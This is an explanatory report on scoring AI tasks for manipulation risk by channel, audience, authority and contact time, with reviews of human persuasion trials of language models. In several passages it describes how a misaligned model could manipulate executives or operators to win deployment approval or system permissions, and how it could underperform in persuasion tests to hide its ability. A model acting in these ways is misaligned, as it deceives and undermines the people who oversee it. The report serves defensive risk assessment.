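# Scoring AI Tasks for Manipulation Risk by Channel, Audience and Contact Time

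## What the score is for and what it estimates

A manipulation-risk score is a number someone gives a task before handing it to an AI system. It estimates how much harm the system could do by influencing the people it reaches during the task, such as engineers checking its work or members of the public chatting with it. A high score is a reason to refuse the task or add precautions. If the score is low, there may still be other reasons to refuse the task.

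Organisations need a score because they have work for capable models today, and nobody can yet establish with confidence what goals a model has. Training can leave a model with a goal that its developers did not intend (researchers call such a model misaligned), and the model may behave well in tests because doing so serves that goal. Whoever assigns tasks must therefore rank them, and turn some down, without knowing whether the model is safe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that the staff who work with a misaligned system are a route to harm alongside flaws in software, because a model that cannot break into a server may be able to persuade an employee to give it access.

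Each task gets its own score because the same model can be close to harmless in one job and dangerous in another. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for tracking AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour and treats it as changing with the conditions of deployment. If a company is considering forty jobs for one model, it learns little about each job from the model's general persuasiveness, which is about the same for all forty, with some variation by subject. The jobs differ in who the output reaches, in what form and for how long.

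### Persuasion, manipulation and propensity

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting information or exploiting a known bias. A model can manipulate someone without saying anything false, for example by playing on their guilt. The two kinds can also occur together, as in the paper's example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

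The score has to count harm from rational persuasion as well as from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to a person by subverting their judgement, from outcome harm, which follows from the person's changed belief or action. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm too. For example, good arguments may convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither party knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A misaligned model could cause such harm deliberately by picking only true facts that support one conclusion. If an executive then approves an unsafe system, the damage is the same as if the model had lied. The score keeps "manipulation" in its name because manipulation is the main worry.

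The model's persuasive ability and its propensity to manipulate both matter. Persuasive ability is the model's measured effect on people under stated test conditions, compared with a control group. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). For propensity, they calculated the share of a model's replies that contained any of eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. For persuasive ability, they compared people who had talked to the model with people who had read static information cards. More frequent use of the tactics did not reliably go with more persuasion, so neither measurement can substitute for the other.

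When a model's goals are untrusted, a low propensity to manipulate in tests is weak evidence of safety, because a model with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while being tested. It is safer to assume that the model will try to manipulate people, and to read the score as the expected harm if it does. Someone with good evidence about the model's propensity can scale the score down.

### Four tasks

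The channel is the form in which the model's output reaches someone, such as a pass/fail signal, a written memo, live text or voice. Contact time is the number of hours one person spends with that output during a task. Authority is what that person can approve, change or release, which determines how much harm follows if the model manipulates them.

Four invented tasks show how differently these can combine.

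In task A, the model writes code for a power company. Automated tests check the code, and 200 senior power-grid engineers see only whether each piece passed or failed. Each engineer spends 20 hours on these results. The engineers have a lot of authority, but the model cannot show them any text it writes.

In task B, the model writes a memo that bears on whether to deploy a new system. Three executives who can approve the deployment each spend three hours with the memo.

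Task C is a voice assistant for a single operator who has access to the company's systems. The operator works with it for 240 hours, or six full working weeks.

Task D is a public text chatbot. Its 100,000 users each spend half an hour with it, and none has any authority over the system.

| Task | Channel | People | Authority | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass/fail results | 200 | Senior roles in running a power grid | 20 | 4,000 |
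| B | Text memo | 3 | Can approve deployment | 3 | 9 |
| C | Voice | 1 | Has system access | 240 | 240 |
| D | Live text | 100,000 | None over the system | 0.5 | 50,000 |

No single column is enough to rank the tasks by risk. The chatbot ranks first by total hours, with 50,000, and the memo ranks last, with nine. The voice assistant ranks first by hours per person, and the chatbot ranks last. Neither measure makes the memo look alarming, although its three readers can release a system with one decision.

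### Choosing the outcome before the formula

Rating each column of such a table from 1 to 5 and multiplying the ratings would give a number to sort tasks by, but that number would not estimate anything in particular, so nobody could tell whether it was too high.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses a weather forecast to show that the same probability can describe different events. A 40 percent chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40 percent of such days. It could also mean that rain is 40 percent likely at any given minute, in which case a dry day is very unlikely. Similarly, the probability that an AI system causes harm could refer to a single interaction or to at least one interaction during the year.

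Task D shows how much the two ways of counting differ. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 0.001 percent chance of coming to serious harm through the chatbot. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 users comes to serious harm is then about 63 percent. The second figure is the right one for ranking tasks, because the person deciding accepts or refuses the whole task, with all its users and hours. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving the choice of event open invites "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the interpretation that makes its own system look safe. A team that wants its project approved would be tempted to do the same.

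With the event fixed as "over the whole task, across everyone it reaches", there are three plausible things to estimate.

Average change in belief is the easiest to measure. Researchers ask people to rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100, expose them to the model, and ask again. But the average is a poor guide to decisions. If each of the three executives in task B moves ten points towards approval, all of them may still say no. If two don't move and the third moves thirty points and signs, the average is the same, but the model has won an approval. The average can also rank models differently from a simple count of successes. In the persuasion tests reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Kimi-K2 produced a larger average shift of opinion than Qwen3-Max (3.96 against 3.25) but succeeded less often (89.0 percent against 95.5 percent).

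The number of people who act is closer to what matters, since harm usually comes from actions. Changes in belief are not a reliable proxy for action. In the health and public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less than participants elsewhere, yet they were more likely to commit to a step such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. But counting the people who act treats all actions as equal. A thousand chatbot users who each buy a useless supplement would count a thousand times as much as one executive who releases an unsafe system, and the task with the largest audience would nearly always score highest.

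Expected harm repairs this by weighting each event by how bad it is. Gasiola and colleagues write it as

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

where $E$ runs over the possible harmful events, $P(E)$ is the probability of each and $s(E)$ its severity. For a manipulation score, every event on the list has the form "someone acts as the model wants, because of this task, and harm follows". Take a 5 percent chance that the memo in task B brings about a bad approval, and set the harm of that approval at 100,000 units. The expected harm is 5,000 units. Let 1,000 chatbot users in task D each lose one unit, and the total is 1,000. The head count put the chatbot far ahead, and expected harm puts the memo ahead by a factor of five. The figures are invented, but no adjustment to a head count could have produced the reversal without bringing in severity.

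The phrase "because of this task" also limits what the score counts. If the executives would have approved the system without reading anything from the model, the memo caused no harm by persuasion. For the same reason, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates a baseline risk without AI before estimating what AI adds. A scorer should likewise ask what the same people would have done with an ordinary memo by a human analyst.

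Expected harm is the best of the three outcomes for this purpose, but also the hardest to estimate. Persuasion trials supply only part of the information needed. The rest has to come from knowing who in the organisation can do what, and how much harm would result if they did the wrong thing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot serve as its output.

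Severity also needs a unit. Murray and colleagues could use dollars for cyberattacks, but a wrongly approved AI system or a slightly misinformed electorate has no obvious price. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission declined to put monetary values on harm to fundamental rights. They suggest that severity can still be ranked on a coarse scale when an exact one is out of reach. That may be enough for tasks A to D, provided the scorer writes the scale down before seeing which task it favours. Gasiola and colleagues also illustrate how the sum can make a catastrophe with a tiny probability look like a minor nuisance, which is a reason to keep the severity figure visible next to the product.

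### One well-placed person or very many people

The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Targeting large populations and targeting high-stakes decision-makers are different mechanisms, and the number of people enters the calculation differently in each.

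Some harms require manipulating only one person in the right position. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites Sotala's 2018 argument that an advanced AI could do catastrophic damage by manipulating a few people who hold power. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of strategic misbehaviour by models, describes a version that closely resembles task B, in which executives rely on a model's analysis, which subtly discredits safety objections, while the model appears compliant to the safety engineers.

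With harms of this type, each additional person gives the model another chance to succeed. If any one of the three executives can approve the deployment alone, and each has a 10 percent chance of being won over independently of the others, the chance that at least one approves is 27 percent. Once one approval has released the system, manipulating the other executives adds no further harm of that kind. If all three must agree, the same assumptions give 0.1 percent. The real figure is probably a good deal higher, because the executives read the same memo and an argument that convinces one is likely to convince the others. If they always decided alike, it would be 10 percent. A scorer therefore needs to know the approval rule as well as the number of approvers.

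Task A scores low, even though it involves 200 engineers with serious authority, because a pass/fail signal offers so little to manipulate anyone with. The chance that a given engineer is manipulated into a harmful act should be far below 1 percent. If it were 1 percent, the chance of at least one such act across all 200 would be 87 percent.

Other harms are small for each person but add up across many people. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments around low-level harm partly because it may become large across a society. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health very slightly but many posts together may affect it a lot. In Task D, the expected harm doubles when the number of users doubles, and no single user adds much to the total. Elections don't fit this pattern as neatly, because a few thousand changed votes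 affect the result only if the margin is narrow enough.

The distinction also affects which safeguards work. A second approver who has not read the memo makes task B safer but does not make the chatbot safer. Limiting the number of users reduces the harm from the chatbot, but this isn't possible for a voice assistant with only one user.

A single task can carry both types. The chatbot's users have no authority over it, but 100,000 members of the public will include some who run hospitals or manage other people's money.

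### Only harm through people

Task A may well be the most dangerous of the four. The code could contain a hidden flaw that passes every automated test and later brings down part of the grid, without the model having influenced any engineer. The score excludes this risk because it covers only harm that results from a change in a person's beliefs or actions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also lists harmful manipulation separately from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Task A needs a separate assessment for sabotage, because a near-zero manipulation score does not predict the result of that assessment.

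Manipulation risk can overlap with other risks. If an operator in task C gives the assistant new permissions after weeks of friendly conversation, that decision makes a loss of control possible. That harm belongs in the manipulation score because it depended on the operator's decision, and anyone who adds up several risk scores should avoid counting it twice.

The score also excludes process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when nothing bad comes of it. If so, a chatbot that pressures its users does some harm to each of them, whatever they go on to do. An organisation that cares about this can add process harm as a separate item, which would be large for task D.

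### Existing methods

As of late 2026, no published score seems to combine persuasive ability, channel, contact time, authority and number of people into one figure per task. Several methods come close in different ways.

In risk analysis, the closest method is Murray and colleagues'. It multiplies how often a chain of events starts by how likely the chain is to run to its end and how much harm results. They intend it to cover harmful manipulation too, but they did their extensive testing on cyberattacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the way banks estimate loan losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the accounts, systems or money within reach. This covers what an AI agent does itself, without having to persuade anyone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026)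 multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate and the harm per success, and adjusts for how widely a developer releases a model, but it is about people misusing AI.

Methods from the study of influence score texts or campaigns rather than tasks. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) scores manipulative text for how long its effects may last and how far they may spread, using weights from a panel of twelve experts. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, grades influence campaigns by how many platforms they affect and whether they reach mainstream media or provoke a political response. According to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, the scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but has limits elsewhere. A memo with three readers would score very low on it. Dassanayake and colleagues address manipulation inside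 organisations, but they offer a structured argument that a deployment is safe, not a number for comparing tasks.

Anyone who wants a manipulation risk score has to build it from two sources. Risk analysis provides the method of multiplying probability by harm, and persuasion research provides evidence on how much people can be swayed. Both parts are respectable, but the combination has no track record, so a scorer should present the results as tentative.

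## Measuring how well the model persuades

To estimate how likely someone is to do what a model urges, a scorer first needs to know how much the model can change people's views. Researchers usually measure this with a randomised trial. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to a text conversation in which the model argues for the statement, or to a control conversation in which a model chats about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

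Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40. The people who heard the arguments finish at 55, and the control group finishes at 42. The model's effect is then 13 percentage points (pp), which is the 15-point rise in the first group minus the 2-point rise that happened without any persuasion. People sometimes answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question for longer. Random assignment matters for a similar reason. If people could choose their conversation, the open-minded might pick the argument, and the measured effect would partly reflect their open-mindedness.

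Some published figures are not comparable with this one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of belief change in conversations with manipulative models, reports an average shift of just under 16. This is the average size of the change regardless of direction, so a move away from the model's position counts as much as an equal move towards it.

The choice of control also affects what the measured effect means. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In task B, the control would be a memo written by a human analyst instead of the model, which is closer to a neutral conversation than to slanted cards.

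### Models against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare frontier models with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes without knowing whether they were talking to a model or a human, and then rated the position again.

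The human persuaders had several advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each.

| Human persuaders | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
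|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The two columns add up to the models' own effect, roughly 13 percentage points. In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their effect by only 1 percentage point, which could be chance.

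The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and typing speeds. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at noticing when their partner had made things up. This suggests that a model could lie without becoming much less persuasive.

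The fourth experiment measured an action. After a conversation of about ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 6.6 points more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about larger ones. The objection is fair, and it applies with more force to a decision about deploying an AI system.

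### Attitudes and actions

A model that is good at changing minds may not be equally good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults, who talked to a model about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed a petition only if they entered a name and email address on a real one. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used different models and persuasion strategies.

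Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition was almost unrelated to the effect on signing it (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, r was 0.18.

Fifteen data points, or eight, are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The strategies in the second experiment also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But other results from the same experiments also suggest that attitude change and signing are not closely related. Giving people facts about the issue was the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Attitudes changed more where participants reported learning more (r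 = 0.87 in the first experiment), but signing was not higher there (r = −0.15). Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did.

A score that estimates harm from people's actions therefore needs a measure of how well the model influences actions. A scorer who used attitude trials to choose between two models for a job might do little better than chance at predicting which would influence people's actions more. The last result also matters for task B, because an executive who already leans towards approval may be easier to persuade to sign than one who is opposed.

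Ideally, the action in the trial would resemble the harmful one. For task B, people who have approved projects before could read a memo about an invented system with a serious flaw. Half would get a memo from a model instructed to win approval, and half would get one from the same model instructed to inform. The difference in approval rates would be the ability figure. For task C, the trial could put operators in a simulated workplace and count how many grant a permission that a written policy forbids. Signing a petition is a tolerable stand-in for what some of the chatbot's users might do in task D, but a poor one for an operator handing over access.

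### Subject, country and propensity

Even a measure of persuasive ability based on people's actions may not carry over to another subject or population. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The model, Gemini 3 Pro, was most effective in finance, where it tried to influence how people invested between two invented funds, and least effective in health, where people chose between two food supplements. In one health condition, people who talked to the model were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who had only read the cards.

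Part of that gap may come from the controls. The health cards were written as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better. The differences between countries are harder to dismiss. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A figure from British adults discussing politics is therefore at best a rough guide to how a power-grid engineer would respond to a technical argument.

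The same experiments bear on whether the score should include propensity. In the public policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them. When it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, the share was 8.8 percent. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their view or agreed to sign a petition. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated negatively with success, while maligning other groups correlated positively with belief change. These are only correlations, and a model may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting.

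If a scorer multiplied ability by these shares, the score would be about 70 percent lower under the second set of instructions than under the first, although people responded about equally to both. So the frequency of tactics is the wrong multiplier. The right one would be the chance that the model tries, during this task, to move people towards a harmful act by any means, including honest argument. Persuasion trials can't measure that chance, because the researchers give the model its goal.

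If the organisation assumes that an untrusted model will try to manipulate people, it sets the chance of an attempt to one. When the same model would do every task and is about equally likely to try in each, this raises all the scores by a common factor and leaves their order unchanged. It also makes every task look dangerous. If the true chance is one in a thousand, the organisation will turn down a lot of useful work until it has evidence about the model's goals that justifies a lower estimate.

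### The persuasion rate

Trials differ in how many people hear the message and how many would have acted anyway. The persuasion rate, which the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in 2007 to study the effect of Fox News on voting, tries to correct for both. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, give it as

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

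where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, and $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares exposed to the message. The last term, $y_0$, is the share who would act without any exposure. Researchers seldom observe it, so they usually put $y_C$ in its place.

Take some invented numbers. A campaign emails 10,000 people a link to a chatbot that asks them to sign a petition, and leaves another 10,000 alone. In the first group 60 percent use the chatbot and 26 percent sign. In the second, 10 percent find the chatbot by themselves and 20 percent sign. Then

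$$f = \frac{0.26 - 0.20}{0.60 - 0.10} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.20} = 0.15$$

The email produced six extra signatures per 100 people. It changed exposure for only 50 of those 100, and about ten of the 50 would have signed anyway. That leaves 40 people to persuade, and six out of 40 is 15 percent. In a trial where everyone in the treatment group talks to the model and nobody in the control group does, the exposure term equals one and doesn't affect the result.

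The formula is meant to estimate the share of people who act after hearing the message, among those who otherwise would not have acted. Jun and Lee show that in general it doesn't estimate this for any group of people. It does if everyone in one group is exposed and no one in the other is, and if the message never puts off someone who would have acted. Otherwise the result can exceed one. Suppose the email raises exposure by only five percentage points and signing from 46 to 50 percent. The formula then gives 1.48, or 148 percent, although no probability can exceed 100 percent. This can happen if the few people exposed because of the email were much less likely than everyone else to sign without it, so that 46 percent is too high a baseline for them.

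Even a correct persuasion rate for one act would not give the chance of a different act that is rare and harmful. Signing a petition, for example, takes little effort and is acceptable to many people who haven't yet done it. Suppose a trial with complete exposure finds that 20 percent of the control group sign, compared with 35 percent of the people who talk to the model. That is a rise of 15 percentage points, a 1.75-fold increase and a persuasion rate of about 19 percent. If the operator in task C has a 0.1 percent chance of granting a dangerous permission without persuasion, adding 15 percentage points gives 15.1 percent, multiplying by 1.75 gives 0.175 percent, and applying the persuasion rate gives 18.8 percent. The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, and nothing in the trial shows which is closest to the truth.

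The rare act is also difficult to measure directly. If a model could persuade one operator in a thousand to do it, a trial with 1,000 operators would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no cases. Researchers also cannot ethically let participants do real damage. The persuasion rate is most useful for comparing models or prompts on the same act. To estimate the probability of harm from that rate, researchers have to judge separately how much more reluctant people are to do the harmful act than the act tested.

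### Comparing models and prompts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants as topics. In the first experiment, the models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate in a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the gap may reflect participants' longer contact with the models.

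Claude models came out as the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok generally as the least, with GPT and Gemini in between. The ranking is firmer at its ends than in the middle. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 6 pp in the second experiment, about three times the likely error, but led GPT-5 by only about 2 pp. And the ranking depends on the prompt. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half told the model to rely on information. The second experiment gave these effects, in percentage points:

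| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Of the four models, GPT-5 has the largest effect with the plain prompt and the smallest with the information prompt. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, so the pattern is probably real. A tester who had used only the information prompt would have rated GPT-5 the safest. The ability figure should therefore be the highest effect found across several serious attempts at prompting.

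These figures measure attitudes, and the models tested date from 2025. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues included models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with data collection ending in May 2026. Because human trials take months, anyone scoring a task for a newer model has to either run a test or assume that the model is at least as persuasive as its predecessors.

### Simulated listeners

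Researchers can also use simulated listeners. One model tries to persuade another, which plays the part of a person and reports its beliefs before and after. This is inexpensive, takes hours instead of months, and lets researchers study harmful requests that they could not put to people. The method's value depends on whether the simulated listener's reported beliefs change when a person's would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes a direct check of this, in which models judge arguments that people have already responded to.

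*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives reason for caution about measuring persuasion with simulated listeners. It compares an ordinary language model as the listener with one whose beliefs follow an explicit network of probabilities. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary listener towards its position (+0.076) and the structured listener slightly away from it (−0.069). Changing the listener also changed how frontier models ranked as persuaders. The structured listener scored higher for human likeness, 81.3 against 64.7, but the judge was also a language model.

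The model may also behave differently with simulated listeners. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in synthetic conversations than in those with real participants. Simulated listeners are good for screening, such as picking the three most promising prompts out of fifty, but the figure used in the score should come from tests with real people.

### Do laboratory results carry over?

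*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI persuasion has had little visible effect in real campaigns. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above the second of six levels on the Breakout Scale.

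This evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an advert produced by a model is different from a conversation with one. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, so the first ones don't cover recent models. The canvassing figures are more informative, but one of them supports the opposite conclusion. Of the people who replied, 10 to 20 percent stayed with the chatbot for an hour or more, several times longer than the typical conversation in the trials.

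In politics, the main obstacle to AI persuasion seems to be getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and winning someone's attention the hard one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves open whether people would choose to have long, dense conversations with AI outside an experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it. If a conversation moves people by 13 percentage points but only 1.7 percent of those targeted take part, the average effect across everyone targeted is about 0.2 points. Still, they estimate, as Simon reports it, that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared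 with $100 with traditional methods.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect the score, because a task already comes with people's attention. The executives in task B will read the memo because reading it is their job, and the operator in task C will spend 240 hours with the assistant. They are more like paid participants than like voters who delete a text message. Even the chatbot's users in task D have opened it by choice. A scorer who has already counted the people a task reaches and their hours shouldn't also lower the ability figure because people are hard to reach.

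The trials also differed from the workplace in that participants volunteered, talked to strangers and had little at stake. An executive who must answer for a bad approval will probably be harder to persuade than someone rating a policy on a slider, while an operator who has come to trust an assistant may be easier. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, and the effects shrink a great deal over the following months.

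Linch rates current AI's persuasion skill somewhere between the median person's and the median professional's. This need not contradict the trials, because Linch's definition includes building relationships, holding the attention of crowds and inventing ideologies, and Linch gives more weight to visible effects in the world than to experiments. A model could be mediocre at those things and still write a better memo than any of an organization's analysts, and the score should measure that narrower ability.

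### Why a test may understate ability

Linch also argues that experiments don't bring out a model's full persuasive ability, partly because researchers have to behave ethically. A model with harmful goals would have no reason to follow research ethics rules. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-4o's written arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich covertly ran the same model on the Reddit forum that the test imitated, it reached the 98th. Its personas there included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The two percentiles aren't strictly comparable, since contractors judged the first and forum users the second.

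Ordinary trials also use models as their developers sell them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 percent. Testing one model would also not detect persuasive ability that another might have learned in training, for example as a side effect of learning to please its users.

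An untrusted model may also hold back during testing. Chen and colleagues report that only one conversation in their second experiment contained a refusal to persuade. This shows that the models attempted the task, but not that they did it as well as they could. A model that wanted access to executives would have a motive to look unpersuasive. A strong result shows that a model can persuade, but a weak one has several possible explanations, so if a model tests far below others of similar general capability, the scorer should enter the others' figure.

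## Rating the channel

Persuasion trials mostly use live text chats, but only one of the four example tasks does, the chatbot in task D. The model reaches people through test results in task A, a memo in task B and speech in task C. The channel rating is a multiplier that corrects the ability figure for this difference. Live text counts as 1, so in a channel rated 0.5 the model has half the effect it would have in a text chat. A tester who measured ability in the task's own channel, for example by having people read memos for task B, should leave the multiplier at 1 to avoid correcting twice.

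### What "richness" includes

The idea of ranking channels comes from media richness theory, which the organisation researchers Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed in the 1980s. They judged a medium by how quickly people can respond, how many cues such as tone and gesture it carries, how personal it is and how varied its language can be. They ranked face-to-face talk as the richest medium, followed by the telephone, written documents and tables of numbers. This order may not match the order of manipulation risk, because Daft and Lengel were studying which medium best helps managers resolve ambiguity, not which one makes it easiest for a model to mislead people.

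Richness also combines features that can vary separately. A long report contains a lot of information, but the reader can't question it. A phone call allows questions but conveys fewer words per minute than text on a screen. A scorer should therefore separately assess how much information the channel conveys per minute, whether the audience can reply, whether the channel includes voice and face, what personal data is available to the model, and whether other people see the exchange.

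### Conversation and the amount of information

The best evidence on static text comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, whose experiments included groups that read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points more than reading its message did, a 41 percent larger effect. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These differences imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10, so a static message had 0.71 times the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o and 0.66 times the effect of one with GPT-4.5.

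That gap reflects more than the ability to reply, because people who chatted also saw much more material. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read.

The amount of material does seem to matter. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, capping the models' reply length and speed erased their lead over coached debaters. The cap cut the average reply from 294 words to 55 and raised the wait for it from under a second to 92 seconds. It reduced the models' effect of about 14 percentage points by 4.2 points. Conversations had almost as many turns (6.4 against 6.5), so the reduction didn't come from people leaving early. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their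 ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat. They also found the slower model more human.

When the model made two thirds fewer claims, its effect fell by only 30 percent, so a cap on output is a useful but limited precaution. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. A cap may also do less to limit effects on actions than on beliefs, because learning more was not linked to signing in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

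Two other sources found no clear advantage for conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans on immigration and school education. A six-turn conversation with GPT-4 did not clearly beat a single generic message. But all the treatments moved people by only about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the experiments were designed to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a message moves people by 3 points, a 41 percent advantage for conversation is 1.2 points, which these experiments could easily have missed.

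*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how persuasive models were relative to humans. It found no significant difference between eight results for one-shot messages and four for interactive exchanges, but with so few results, the margin of error was about three times the size of the difference. If conversation made humans and models more persuasive by the same amount, this comparison would not show it.

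So 0.7 is a reasonable multiplier for a short message. The memo in task B could be much longer than 200 words. If part of the advantage of conversation is that it provides more material, a long memo would have some of that advantage too, but executives skim. A scorer could defend any multiplier from 0.6 to 1 for task B.

### Personal data and other people

In the trials so far, models have persuaded people little better by tailoring arguments to what they know about them, though many people worry about this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested three kinds of personalisation, from telling the model a person's starting opinion and reasons to training it on conversations labelled with nine demographic and political details. On average they added 0.43 percentage points, about 5 percent of the typical effect, and none added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues'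 tailored messages also did no better than their generic one.

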